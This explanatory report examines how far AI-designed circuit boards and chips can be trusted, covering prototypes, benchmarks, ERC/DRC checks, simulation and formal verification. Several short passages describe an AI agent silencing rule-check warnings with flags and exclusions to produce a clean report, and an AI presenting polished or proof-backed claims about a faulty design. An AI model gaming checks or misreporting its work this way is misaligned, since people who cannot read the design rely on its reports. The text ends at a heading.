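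Diode Computers, a Brooklyn company that designs and manufactures circuit boards with AI, built the prototypes. According to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026), the model's work covered the board layouts, the choice of components and the firmware (the software that runs on the device).

Diode judged the designs, but it and Anthropic both benefit if the designs work. The two companies also have the expertise to notice when a design fails. Diode had earlier helped Anthropic train Claude on simple electronics tasks, such as reading a chip's datasheet and working out which parts the chip needs around it. Ur Rehman, writing for Diode, described the goal of their work together as hardware that customers could plug into "test stands, planes and robots".

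Three successes out of three is a small sample. By the rule Lijo gives for runs without errors, we can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 63%. This bound also assumes that the three devices, which Anthropic chose, are typical of what other people might ask for.

Anthropic also reported that its new model scored 69% on PCB Gym, an internal test of board design, up from 25% for Claude Fable 5. This is a large improvement between two closely related models, but it still leaves plenty of room for errors. If each design had a 69% chance of being right, three designs would all be right about a third of the time, so the score is consistent with the working prototypes.

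OpenAI's device lets a user talk to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* presents it as part of a wider effort to help engineers design, simulate and build physical products. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026) that two members of OpenAI's hardware team completed the design in less than a week, as a side project. GPT-6 Astra designed the case and the internal structure that holds the parts, chose the electronic components, designed the circuit board, and wrote the firmware and the user interface. A contract manufacturer then produced a small batch of prototypes in under a month.

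OpenAI wanted to find out whether the model could do all of this without a person directly modifying the design. Under that condition, an engineer could not move a part by hand, but could still notice that it was in the wrong place and tell the model to move it. Two people from a hardware team could give such instructions, while a beginner would not know they were needed.

The device was not ready for mass production. It still needed several rounds of review and changes, because Astra had not always allowed for the manufacturer's capabilities, tolerances (how far the real dimensions may differ from the drawing), or details of assembly. A design can have these faults and still yield a few working prototypes. For example, a case that barely fits around its board may close when one prototype is assembled patiently, but fail to close on one in ten units in a factory.

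Neither company's result answers the question about the hot car, because a working prototype is not evidence that the device would survive heat, age or a failing power supply. Anthropic's claim also covers only the "circuitry", not the whole design, so a device could need no circuit fixes and still have a button in an awkward place.

The models are still improving quickly. 凤凰网 also reported that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, a benchmark of rebuilding three-dimensional parts and identifying connections on circuit boards. Astra scored 0.594.

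### What hobbyists report

*Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (Svensson, 2026) describes a recent success. Svensson, who makes music with a modular synthesizer, asked Claude to design a module that would play background chords. The model worked for about half an hour on the board, the software and some pictures of the result. Svensson had set aside a weekend for repairs, but the module worked when Svensson switched it on. The project cost about $200.

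The account also shows how much Svensson contributed. When the components arrived, Svensson measured them because their documentation left out some details, and the measurements led to a small revision of the board before it went to the factory. Otherwise, the parts might not have fitted the first boards. Svensson had designed several boards before and knew that the project was fairly easy, because a ready-made processor board handles most of the device's functions.

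Svensson did find one clear design flaw, which was that the control knobs are so close together that the module is unpleasant to play. No benchmark in the table above would have caught this, since none tests whether the controls leave enough room for a hand. The flaw mattered little to Svensson, who planned to set the controls once and leave them alone.

Participants in the September discussion had more mixed results. One designed a board with an AI model in about an hour. The manufactured board worked, but both the participant and the AI had made mistakes, most of them fixable with a soldering iron. Another tried AI models on circuits built around small 8-bit processors and found that the simpler schematics were usually fine but the layouts were terrible every time. A third found AI helpful for discussing components but said it had failed spectacularly every time it tried to design a board.

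Counting such reports would not give an error rate, because people are probably keener to write about a board that works than one that doesn't. For example, if 500 people succeed and 500 fail, and one in ten of the successful people posts about it but only one in fifty of the others does, readers will see 50 successes and 10 failures. The success rate will appear to be 83% when it is really 50%. These posting rates are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. The bias can also favor failures, for example when a thread attracts people who are annoyed by exaggerated claims.

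Timing is another source of bias. People often write when a board arrives or first lights up, so the original post would rarely include a fault that appears later, such as after six months in a damp shed. One participant had paid $178 for five assembled boards and was waiting to get home and find out whether they worked.

The sample also leans towards people with some skill, because people who post detailed descriptions of their mistakes must first have been able to find them. A beginner whose board has a hidden fault will report a success, so the sample counts many undetected errors as correct designs.

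### How prototypes can work when benchmark scores are low

This is partly because models have improved. HWE-Bench tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the EDA Bench results date from May 2026. Newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, designed the devices. GPT-5.5's score of 4.58% is a poor estimate of how they would score on the same boards.

The tasks also differ. An agent in EDA Bench has to reproduce the behaviour of a particular board, including every required connector. Someone designing a synthesizer can change requirements that prove awkward and buy a ready-made module for the hardest part. Svensson, for example, told Claude that the size of the module was flexible. Designing this way is sensible, and it makes success easier.

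Reported success rates also depend on how a design is judged. A benchmark can fail a circuit that works, as happened ten times in the pcbGPT comparison, while someone who tries a prototype on a desk for an afternoon can miss a fault. The true share of sound designs may lie between the rates reported by strict benchmarks and by satisfied users.

Expert selection can widen the difference further. If each design again has a 69% chance of being right and separate attempts are independent, a team that asks for three designs has a 97% chance of getting at least one good one. An engineer can then pick out the good design and build a working prototype. Someone who cannot tell the designs apart has to choose at random, so their chance of success is still 69%. Extra attempts are cheap, as the best EDA Bench run cost about $5 per board in model usage.

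None of this evidence measures how often a beginner ends up with a bad board. The benchmarks involve no users, and their prompts come from people who understand electronics and have already done some of the beginner's hardest work. Qiu and colleagues rewrote vague project descriptions as clear requirements and added missing details from the finished designs. The pcbGPT prompts name the connections that the circuit must provide, and many of them name specific parts. A beginner might ask for "a sensor for my greenhouse" and never mention the humidity. The AI could then design what the beginner asked for and still produce a board that is unsuitable for the greenhouse.

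Experts were present throughout the device projects. *pcbGPT* is explicit about needing them and describes its schematics as drafts for "hardware-literate users" to inspect and correct. Its 8% failure rate is measured before this review, and a beginner's review would barely lower it.

A beginner's boards could be better than the benchmark scores suggest, because many beginners want something simple, and the pcbGPT results for simple circuits were excellent. They could also be worse, because of the unclear requests and the missing layout checks. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people with no training in electronics and ask them to describe devices they want. An AI system would design the boards, a factory would build them, and the owners would say which ones they considered finished. Engineers would then test every board, including those whose owners had no complaints.

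## Which circuit-board errors get past automatic checks?

A beginner with an AI-designed board can run the same basic checks as an engineer, because KiCad is free and includes an electrical rules check (ERC), a design rules check (DRC) and a circuit simulator. But a board can pass ERC and DRC and still destroy its processor. Both checks compare the design with a list of rules and with itself, so they miss mistakes about a real part, or about what the owner wanted, if those mistakes are consistent throughout the design.

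### What ERC tests

A schematic consists of symbols joined by lines. Each symbol represents a part, and each of its pins has a number, a name and an electrical type, such as "output" or "power input". ERC follows the lines and looks for combinations its rules forbid. According to KiCad's manual, the program by default reports an error when a pin connects to nothing, when two outputs share a wire, or when a power input has no power output to supply it. It also warns about labels that differ only in capitalization, because a wire labelled "3v3" does not connect to one labelled "3V3".

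These rules can prevent expensive mistakes. In *A Love Letter to... KiCAD ERC*, Redero, an electronics engineer, recalls three personal errors that reached manufacture. A typo in a label left a microprocessor without power. One chip had the wrong footprint and couldn't be mounted. The third error swapped the transmit and receive lines of a serial link, so software couldn't be loaded onto the board. Redero believes that better use of ERC could have prevented all three.

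But ERC finds the swapped lines only if both transmitting pins on a wire have the type "output". Most microcontroller pins can send or receive depending on the software, so their symbols usually give them the type "bidirectional", and ERC allows two of those on a wire. The designer has to change the transmitting pin's type to "output" first. In Redero's count of KiCad's standard library, about 53% of pins are bidirectional and only 2% are outputs.

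ERC also doesn't check whether a symbol matches the real chip. An AI system might draw a symbol that labels pin 3 "ground" when the chip's ground is actually pin 4. If the AI then connects pin 3 to ground, the schematic is consistent and passes ERC, but the board grounds the wrong pin. To prevent this, a designer writing on All About Circuits checks every pin's number, name and type against the datasheet after drawing each new symbol. The designer suggests checking again when the schematic is done, because after a break a person is less likely to repeat the same error.

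A report can also be clean because someone has silenced the warnings. KiCad lets users exclude a single violation or ignore a whole category, and it keeps these choices for later checks. Users can also remove a warning by adding a power flag, a symbol that declares that a wire carries power. Designers often need one because ERC does not detect power that arrives through an ordinary connector. Redero shows that a misplaced flag can hide a missing power supply. An AI agent told to produce a clean report could also add flags and exclusions. KiCad displays the number of exclusions next to the number of errors, so even a beginner can notice the exclusions and ask why they were made.

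### What DRC tests

The design rule check (DRC) works on the board's layout. KiCad's *Inspecting a board* explains that it tests whether the board meets the limits in the project's settings and whether the pads connect as the schematic requires. Mintlify's *design rules*, a summary of KiCad's code, lists tests of copper spacing, track width and drilled hole diameter, among others. An optional test looks for any other differences between the board and the schematic.

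A design rule check (DRC) tests a board against the limits and schematic it is given. If the limits allow tracks thinner than the factory can make, DRC accepts a board that the factory will reject or make badly. If the schematic sends a signal to the wrong pin, DRC accepts copper that connects to that pin.

DRC checks the pads on the board but has no measurements of the part that will sit on them. Redero's ill-fitting chip came in a package that manufacturers sell with different spacings between the legs. ERC can help a little by comparing the footprint's name with a pattern stored in the symbol, but according to Redero, KiCad leaves this test off by default. The test also doesn't help if the pattern is missing or wrong.

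### What simulation tests

A circuit simulator calculates voltages, which ERC and DRC do not. It replaces each part with a mathematical model and solves the equations for the whole circuit. KiCad's *SPICE Simulation* describes a built-in connection to ngspice, an open-source simulator that can find the steady voltages in a circuit, follow them over time, or show how they respond to a changing input.

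Predictable Designs' *6 Hardware Decisions You Should NEVER Trust AI to Make* describes a first-time inventor who asked an AI system for a latch, a small circuit that holds a signal on or off until something changes it. The circuit didn't work, and days of adjusting component values didn't help. The inventor asked the AI to rework the design and received a more polished answer, with pin tables and checkmarks, that contained the same wrong circuit. An engineer at Predictable Designs then rebuilt the circuit in a simulator, where it failed as it had on the bench, and worked out that the product needed a different type of latch.

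Simulation needs a model of each part, but some parts have no model, according to the course notes *KiCad SPICE Modeling*. *pcbGPT* reports that boards combining microcontrollers, sensors and power supplies often lack these models, so its own checks do not include simulation. The design program Altium checks for missing models and wrongly matched pins before it runs a simulation. But a model can pass both checks and still describe a different part from the one on the board.

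Someone also has to choose the circuit's inputs and decide which results are acceptable. For their simulations, Qiu and colleagues had human experts build a working reference circuit for each task and put it into a test program. A beginner has no reference circuit and may not know which voltages matter.

### A regulator that passes ERC and DRC

Suppose a board needs a 3.3-volt supply for its microcontroller. An adjustable regulator can provide it from a higher voltage, with two resistors to set the output. Resistor $R_1$ runs from the output to the regulator's feedback pin, and $R_2$ runs from that pin to ground. Together they return a fraction $R_2/(R_1+R_2)$ of the output voltage to the feedback pin. The regulator raises or lowers its output until this fraction equals a fixed reference voltage inside the chip, so

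$$V_{\text{out}} = V_{\text{ref}}\left(1+\frac{R_1}{R_2}\right)$$

The designer, human or AI, assumes a reference of 0.6 volts and picks 45.3 kΩ for $R_1$ and 10 kΩ for $R_2$:

$$0.6 \times (1 + 4.53) = 3.32\ \text{volts}$$

But the part on the board has a reference of 0.8 volts. The real output is

$$0.8 \times (1 + 4.53) = 4.42\ \text{volts}$$

Many 3.3-volt microcontrollers have an absolute maximum of 4 volts or less, so this can destroy the chip the first time someone turns the board on. With the 0.8-volt part, $R_1$ should have been about 31.6 kΩ.

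The circuit passes the electrical rules check (ERC) because the regulator has an input supply, its feedback pin connects to both resistors, and the microcontroller's supply pin connects to a power source. ERC has no rule that uses the resistor values. The supply wire is probably labeled "+3V3", but the label only names the wire and doesn't set its voltage.

The layout also passes the design rule check (DRC). A 45.3 kΩ resistor and a 31.6 kΩ resistor can come in the same package and use the same pads, so the layout would be identical with the right value.

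This kind of mistake occurs in AI designs. *pcbGPT* lists wrong feedback resistors among the common faults in its failed circuits. In one task, a 12-volt to 5-volt converter, 13 of the 20 circuits did not work, and 8 of those had a wrong value on at least one supporting part.

Someone with the datasheet could find the fault in a minute or two by looking up the reference voltage for the exact part number and redoing the calculation, but they would have to know to check that voltage.

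A simulation would also reveal the error if the regulator's model has a 0.8-volt reference. If the designer uses a generic model and types in 0.6 volts, the simulator will show 3.32 volts.

Someone who knows none of this could still find the fault with a cheap multimeter by measuring the supply before fitting the microcontroller. But fully assembled boards arrive with the microcontroller already in place, and it may be damaged by the time the meter shows 4.42 volts. The owner might also measure nothing and look for a bug in the software instead.

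### When each kind of error shows

The table sorts the main kinds of board error by when someone could notice them. "On screen" means that a person with the right knowledge could notice the error from the design files alone.

| Error | On screen | At first power-on | Only in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pinout or part variant | Yes, beside the datasheet | Usually, if the part fits at all | If the variant differs only in its limits |
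| Invented part | Yes, or when someone tries to buy it | No, because nobody can build the board | No |
| Missing support component | Yes, beside the datasheet | Often | If the circuit works most of the time |
| Misread requirement | Yes, to someone who knows the intended use | Rarely | Usually |
| Antenna or signal-timing fault | Partly, to a specialist | If the link fails completely | Often, as short range or occasional errors |
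| Heat | By calculation | If severe | Usually |
| Tolerance or assembly fault | By calculation or a manufacturer's review | On some units | On others |

**Wrong pinouts and variants.** Predictable Designs reports seeing boards designed almost entirely with AI whose footprints did not match the parts. Electronic Specifier's *AI schematic generation shifts the engineering bottleneck to verification* notes that chips in one family can have different pin arrangements, sometimes distinguished only by the last few characters of the part number. Qiu and colleagues found that models connected pins with conventional names, such as "CLK" or "RST", very accurately, but often left out or made up connections when pins could do several jobs or chips needed several separate ground connections.

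**Invented parts** are among the easiest errors for a beginner to catch, because no shop sells them. Software can catch them earlier. The *pcbGPT* system rejects any component that is not in the local KiCad library, and if the AI refers to a pin that doesn't exist, the system returns a list of the real ones. An invented feature of a real part is harder to spot, because the part itself can still be bought.

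**Missing support components.** Most chips need a few small parts around them, such as capacitors to steady the supply. If one is missing from the schematic, ERC has no unconnected pin to report. Of the 115 circuits that the human grader of *pcbGPT* judged not to work, 59% had a supporting part that was missing, unnecessary or of the wrong type, 40% had a wrong connection between two sections, and 34% had a supporting part with the wrong value. Many had several faults. Some of these faults may have remained after ERC reported them, because the system had a limited number of attempts to repair each circuit.

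In the same analysis, stronger models made fewer errors, and more of the remaining errors were subtle ones, such as wrong component values, which are less likely to stop a circuit from working altogether. That is good for an engineer who will review the draft, but a beginner is less likely to notice a wrong capacitor on a working board than a board that doesn't work at all.

**Misread requirements** can get past automatic checks. Electronic Specifier examines a draft design for a small audio recorder that should store speech and support "real-time transcription". That phrase could mean that the recorder, a phone or a remote server does the transcribing, and each choice needs different hardware. The draft's memory chip holds 134,217,728 bytes. Uncompressed speech at a modest quality takes 32,000 bytes a second, so the chip fills up after about 70 minutes. If the owner wanted to record a three-hour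 meeting, the chip is too small, even though every connection on the board is correct. A two-minute test recording would not reveal the problem.

A chip antenna can be connected correctly to a radio in the schematic and still work poorly. Its performance also depends on the parts that match it to the radio, the clear space around it, its distance from the edge of the board, and the device's case. A beginner who tests the device with a phone on the same desk may not notice that it loses contact in the next room.

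Fast digital signals have a similar problem. The current in a track has to return to its source, usually through the ground copper underneath. A gap in that copper makes the current take a longer route, which can distort the signal and interfere with others. Quilter, which sells software that checks for this, says a board can have every connection in place and pass DRC while its return paths are broken. It quotes someone who used AI tools with KiCad and called the tools "moderately good" at board design but "very bad" with high-frequency signals.

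**Heat.** Suppose a simple regulator turns 5 volts into 3.3 volts while supplying half an amp. The 1.7-volt drop produces 0.85 watts of heat. If the chip warms by 100°C for every watt, it runs at 110°C in a 25°C room, below a typical limit of 125°C. In a car at 60°C, it would reach 145°C. ERC and DRC don't calculate temperatures, so they wouldn't catch this, and the board would work normally on a desk.

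Electronic Specifier warns that a design can seem fine based on its average current while a short burst of current to the radio or memory pulls the supply voltage too low. Whether that crashes a particular unit can depend on small differences between its parts, so one prototype may work while another built from the same files fails. A board can also pass its electrical tests but have its programming connector behind the wall of the case. The article identifies these risks in the draft recorder but does not report that anyone built the device.

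### How often valid-looking projects fail electrically

In GPT-5.5's medium- and extra-high-effort runs on *EDA Bench*, at most one of the 56 projects that the grader could read got full marks.

This figure may include boards that failed ERC and DRC, because the grader could read a project that had failed both, so it does not measure how often bad boards get past those checks. The researchers list the common faults but do not report how often each one occurred. KiCad's rules suggest that ordinary checks would find some of these faults.

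| Fault in *EDA Bench* | What is wrong | Would ERC or DRC report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated pads | A connector's pads lead nowhere | Usually, unless the design marks them as deliberately unconnected |
| Split connections | Pins that belong together sit on separate pieces of copper | Yes, if the schematic joins them; no, if it separates them too |
| Short circuits | Two tracks touch | Yes, if they belong to different connections |
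| Wrong pin order | A signal reaches the wrong pin of a connector | Usually not |
| Missing active circuit | The chip that should do the work is absent or unconnected | Only if it is present but unconnected |
| Weak power connections | A chip lacks power, ground or an enabling signal | Often, if its pin types are right |
| Poor high-speed tracks | Paired tracks are missing or badly routed | Only if someone has set rules for them |

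A wrong pin order is especially easy to overlook. The researchers found that agents often placed connectors with plausible labels but wired them wrongly. Someone looking at a picture of the board would see a USB socket in the right place.

The benchmark's grader can find such faults, but it does not test heat, electrical safety or whether the power supplies turn on in the right order, so a design with a perfect score could still have faults in any of these areas.

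### Constraint solvers

A constraint solver gives software some of the information that ERC lacks. The designer writes the equations and limits that a circuit must satisfy, and the solver tests whether any permitted values of the circuit's parts could violate them.

The designer might require the regulator's output to stay within 5% of 3.3 volts, or between 3.14 and 3.46 volts. The results below assume that the resistors are accurate to 1% and the reference voltage to 2%.

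| Reference voltage in the solver's data | $R_1$ | Calculated output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 V (correct) | 45.3 kΩ | 4.27 to 4.59 V | Fail |
| 0.8 V (correct) | 31.6 kΩ | 3.21 to 3.45 V | Pass |
| 0.6 V (wrong) | 45.3 kΩ | 3.20 to 3.44 V | Pass |

In the last row, the faulty board passes the solver's check because the solver's data contain the designer's mistake. It would help if someone else had already entered the regulator's properties from the datasheet. That entry could prevent the mistake for everyone who uses the part, but an error in it could make all of their boards faulty.

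Other constraints cover connections. The checker that Qiu and colleagues built marks a microcontroller pin as locked once a design has assigned it a function, and reports a conflict if the design uses the pin again. *pcbGPT* describes TypedSchematics, a system that assigns types to the connections between circuits, much as a programming language assigns types to data, so that software can reject incompatible combinations. While laying out a board, Quilter's software applies physical rules such as keeping ground copper under tracks that carry fast signals and holding pairs of tracks to a calculated spacing.

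A solver cannot test a requirement that nobody has written down. If the owner of the audio recorder never says how long a meeting lasts, the solver has no basis for rejecting a memory chip that holds 70 minutes of audio.

### Pre-validated circuit blocks

Reusing circuits that somebody has already built and tested also reduces the amount of checking. A block might be a complete 3.3-volt supply, with the right resistors for its regulator. The AI then doesn't have to choose the resistor values, and software only has to check the block's connections to the rest of the board, such as whether the input voltage is in range and whether the load draws too much current.

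A ready-made radio module, for example, removes many decisions that could go wrong for someone who cannot check a radio design. Predictable Designs says that a bare radio chip may cost a couple of dollars less than a pre-certified module. But the buyer of the bare chip has to tune the antenna, pay for full certification tests, and repeat the tests whenever the board layout or the case changes.

A circuit block's earlier tests apply only to the conditions they covered. A power supply that stayed cool on a large board may overheat on a small one, and two blocks that work separately may interfere with each other. Predictable Designs warns of designs in which every individual answer was correct but the subsystems failed to work together. A solver can add up the current each block draws if the library records it, but it cannot account for an aluminium case that the owner chooses after the board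 is finished, which may block the radio signal.

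## Does the same problem arise in chip design, where checking is a profession?

Chip companies employ verification engineers to find errors in other people's designs, but errors still reach the factory. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents from chip projects reported first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production. Unlike beginners, these engineers can read a design, but a chip can encounter far more situations than anyone can test.

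### How a chip team checks its code

One team writes the RTL. A second team reads the same specification and builds the testbench. The testbench computes the expected outputs with a *reference model* and uses a *scoreboard* to compare them with the design's outputs.

Reddi and Tschand explain in *Week 13* of their course notes on AI and hardware design that having separate teams write the design and its tests keeps one person's misreading of the specification from ending up in both.

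Engineers choose some test inputs by hand because they expect those inputs to expose problems, and software generates the rest at random within limits the engineers set. To decide when to stop, the team measures *coverage*, the share of items on a list that the tests have exercised. The list might contain every line of code, every branch of every if-statement, or situations the engineers thought of, such as a full queue receiving one more item. A line counts as covered once a test reaches it, even if the line is wrong.

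For example, a small circuit might be designed to output the absolute value of a 20-bit signed number. Its RTL negates the input if it is negative and otherwise outputs it unchanged. Tests with inputs 5 and −5 together exercise every line and both branches, and both give the right answer, so the circuit passes with 100% coverage.

But 20-bit signed numbers run from −524,288 to 524,287. The negation of −524,288 doesn't fit, so it wraps around to −524,288, and the circuit outputs a negative absolute value. This happens for exactly one of the $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) possible inputs.

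### How much a passing test is worth

The chance that 10,000 random tests include that one input is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{20}}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.0095$$

or about 1%. A 95% chance of finding the fault takes about 3.1 million tests.

The fault would appear much sooner in the finished chip. If the chip uses this circuit a million times a second on random inputs, the fault will occur about once a second.

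An engineer who knows how computers store negative numbers would try the most negative one early on and find the fault with a single test. The number of passed tests means little to someone who doesn't know how the tests were chosen. A beginner whose AI reports that a design has passed 10,000 tests can't tell whether they included the most negative number.

This circuit is small enough for software to try every input. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take 585 years. Circuits with memory are even harder to check, because their output also depends on earlier inputs. Reddi and Tschand estimate that even a simple processor has about $2^{10,000}$ possible states.

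The best-known escape of this kind is the Pentium division bug. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong. The cause was missing entries in a lookup table, and Intel estimated that the error affected about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. Testing a billion random divisions would have had only an 11% chance of exposing it. No software update could repair the table, and according to Reddi and Tschand, the bug cost Intel $475 million. They add that the usual coverage measures missed the faulty cases because nobody knew to look for them.

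Tests can also exercise a bug and still pass. In *Verify the Verifier*, Houngninou and colleagues (2026) put 564 bugs into four circuit blocks from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. In 68 cases, the tests exercised a bug that changed the design's behavior, yet every test passed. This can happen because a scoreboard, which checks the design's outputs against expected values, misses differences in anything it doesn't compare.

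The researchers then had a language model compare records of the passing runs with the specification. Using this comparison, they confirmed that 41 of the 68 bugs violated the specification. For each of the 41, they had a formal statement that was false for the buggy design and provably true for the original. The other 27 may be violations that the method missed, or changes that the specification allows.

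The tests didn't necessarily catch the remaining 496 bugs. Some may have had no effect, and the tests may never have reached others. The detection rate was therefore at most 88%, in testbenches that professionals had written for a serious product.

### How often chips need another round

Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, conducts its survey with the Wilson Research Group every two years. It reports that the 2026 edition had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on chips with fixed circuits and 284 on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Verification took about half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule.

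The 5% success rate is for the fixed chips, down from 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, gives earlier figures of 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022. Siemens EDA changed how it recruits participants in 2024, so the last two surveys are the easiest to compare. Some of the fall between those two may still reflect who answered. More people who design processors and AI accelerators took part in 2026, and those chips are hard to get right. Harry Foster, who writes about the results for Siemens, says the study does not establish a cause.

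A team can be extremely good at finding errors and still have a 5% success rate, because a chip has many bugs and missing a single one can force a respin. Suppose, for illustration, that the RTL starts with 1,000 bugs and the team has the same independent chance of finding each one. That chance would have to be 99.7% for the team to find every bug 5% of the time, and 99.8% for it to find every bug 14.4% of the time.

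Logic errors remain a major cause of respins, but participants also blamed firmware, power, timing, safety and security. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that a product can fail even when each block is correct, the tests have reached full coverage and the formal proofs have succeeded. The blocks may interact in a way that no team was responsible for checking.

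AI is now common in chip verification. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants reported using it beyond trials, though only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated into their verification work. They mainly use it to trace bugs, write tests and analyse coverage. The survey doesn't show whether AI raised or lowered the number of respins.

### How good AI-written RTL is

The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent on one of the newest benchmarks scored only 16.6%. The agent ran on Claude Fable 5.1. ChipAgents is a startup that helps customers automate chip design, and its chief executive said that the company had made the benchmark more difficult. The score shows that hard tasks are still beyond the best agents, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would do on a simple circuit.

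Older, higher scores deserve some suspicion. *NotSoTiny* (Kestor and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier RTL benchmarks for using small numbers of mostly trivial designs, checking answers with little rigour, and including problems that models may have seen in training. Its benchmark draws on hundreds of designs from Tiny Tapeout, a community whose members have their small designs manufactured together. The benchmark periodically adds new designs so that models can't rely on remembered answers. Its tasks proved harder for models than those in earlier benchmarks.

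A benchmark that checks answers with a weak testbench has the same problem as the OpenTitan tests, and some of the answers it marks correct contain bugs it missed. It's hard to say how many, because the OpenTitan experiment used artificial bugs in human-written code, and there seems to be no comparable count for AI-written RTL that has passed a benchmark's tests.

RTL can also pass a simulation but be impossible to manufacture. RTL languages include commands that only a simulator can carry out, such as printing a message. A beginner would discover some of these when the next program in the chain rejects the code.

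AI agents have nevertheless designed whole processors. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent from their company, Verkor. The agent received a 219-word requirements document and worked for 12 hours without help. It produced several versions of a processor that follows RISC-V, an open standard defining the instructions a processor must carry out. The output was a layout ready to send to a factory, with a clock speed of 1.48 GHz. Verkor compares its performance to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011.

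The agent could work from a 219-word, incomplete description of a processor because the RISC-V standard already defines what every instruction does. The standard also makes the result easier to check, since engineers have written public test programs and reference simulators for it. A chip for a new kind of hearing aid would have no such standard, so 219 words would leave most of its behaviour unspecified.

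### How OpenAI checked its chip designs

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which covers processor cores that models wrote from a specification and improvements to existing circuits. The two kinds of work need different checks.

凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models redesigned arithmetic circuits in Jalapeño, the company's own chip for running AI models. OpenAI estimates that this reduced logic cell area by about 13% in one type of computing unit and 10% in another. The models also rewrote RTL for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD included some of these changes in a chip design it recently sent for manufacture.

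The models used software from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design tools, to check whether each change preserved the circuit's function. OpenAI then confirmed the Jalapeño improvements on manufactured chips. AMD validated further changes to blocks of its next flagship CPU.

This kind of work is much easier to verify when there is an existing circuit to compare against. An equivalence check can prove that the old and new versions give the same outputs for every possible input, and nobody has to write down what the circuit is for. The check sometimes has to allow for differences in timing. For example, one of OpenAI's new multipliers delivers its answer after one clock cycle, while the original took two. An equivalence check also preserves the original's mistakes, so a faster version of the absolute-value circuit would pass only if it also got −524,288 wrong.

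When a model writes a processor from a specification, there may be no original to compare it with. OpenAI tested this with tasks based on two open-source RISC-V cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Its best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged just over 0.7 on the PicoRV32 tasks and about 0.75 on the Ibex tasks. These scores are normalised, so they don't mean that 70% or 75% of the processors were correct.

All five models that OpenAI tested scored higher when they wrote a core from scratch than when they improved an existing one. According to OpenAI, this is because a model writing a new core could leave out features, such as some additional instructions or the performance counters, which record events inside the processor so engineers can find out why a program is slow. The higher scores therefore don't show that the new cores would make better products.

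OpenAI says that future versions of the test need stricter functional requirements, limits on chip area, and timing checks after software has turned the RTL into a physical design. 凤凰网 doesn't list the functional tests the cores had to pass, but these plans suggest that a core could do well without having every feature of the original, and without anyone establishing that it would meet its timing as a physical chip.

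That might be fine for comparing models, but someone who ordered a processor and couldn't read RTL might not discover the missing counters until a program ran slowly and an engineer tried to find out why.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification avoids the problem of choosing test inputs. An engineer states a property that the design must have, and software searches for any permitted sequence of inputs that would violate it. The software may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time or memory. Reddi and Tschand say that formal verification works well for small, critical blocks and narrow properties, but that nobody can use it to verify every behaviour of a whole modern processor.

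*Formal Verification First*, a sponsored article in Semiconductor Engineering from the formal-verification company Axiomise, contrasts the certainty of a formal proof with the unreliability of AI output. But a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, and the article acknowledges that specifications are often incomplete or ambiguous.

The faulty absolute-value circuit can pass several reasonable-looking proofs. In the table, $x$ is the input and $y$ is the output.

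| Property | Result for the faulty circuit |
|---|---|
| $y$ is never negative | Fails, with $x = -524{,}288$ as the counterexample |
| If $x$ is zero or more, $y = x$ | Proved |
| If $x$ is negative, $y = -x$, calculated in 20 bits | Proved |
| $y$ is never negative, assuming that $x$ is never $-524{,}288$ | Proved |

The first property immediately catches the fault that 10,000 random tests would probably miss. The second is incomplete because it doesn't cover negative inputs.

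The third property looks like a full description of what the circuit should do with negative numbers. But the software also calculates $-x$ in 20 bits, so the property contains the same overflow as the design. An AI system that overlooked the overflow when writing the circuit could easily write this property too. It could then truthfully report a mathematical proof even though the circuit was wrong.

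The last property may be sensible if the rest of the chip can never send −524,288. But somebody has to check that assumption, and a person who reads only the word "proved" won't know it exists.

Even experts can write a property that doesn't check what they meant it to check. Reddi and Tschand give an example for a queue that must never overflow. The property requires that if the queue is full when another part of the chip tries to add an item, the number of items equals the queue's capacity. Many designs define "full" as having exactly that number of items, so the property is true by definition and would still hold if the queue overwrote an old item with the new one.

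Another example is a property that is supposed to mean every request eventually gets a response. It actually requires a response within 16 clock ticks, and it doesn't match responses to requests. If two requests arrive close together and the chip responds to only one, that response can satisfy the property for both.

Language models can write such properties from a plain description. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Verification, Testing, and Design*, Jha, Hassan and colleagues review a system that got 89% of them right in both form and function. They also report that AI-written testbenches were good at finding bugs but did less well at covering every aspect of a design and reflecting its intended behaviour. They say researchers have paid too little attention to whether a set of properties is complete. The work they review used older models.

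Newer models do better, at least for software. ScienceToStartup summarises a 2026 evaluation in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. The benchmark's automatic scoring accepted 81.3%. For the difference, about one problem in six, somebody had to read the specification and decide whether it was good enough, and anyone who can't read it has to trust the model.

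Using one model for both design and verification also removes the protection that chip companies get from separate teams. Reddi and Tschand warn that if similar models write the RTL and its properties, both may contain the same misreading of the specification.

A proof about RTL also doesn't cover the physical chip. It can't show that a signal will arrive in time once software has placed the gates, or that the chip will work when it gets hot. Engineers need other checks for these, as they do for a circuit board, which can pass ERC and DRC and still overheat.

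### Proof is getting cheaper

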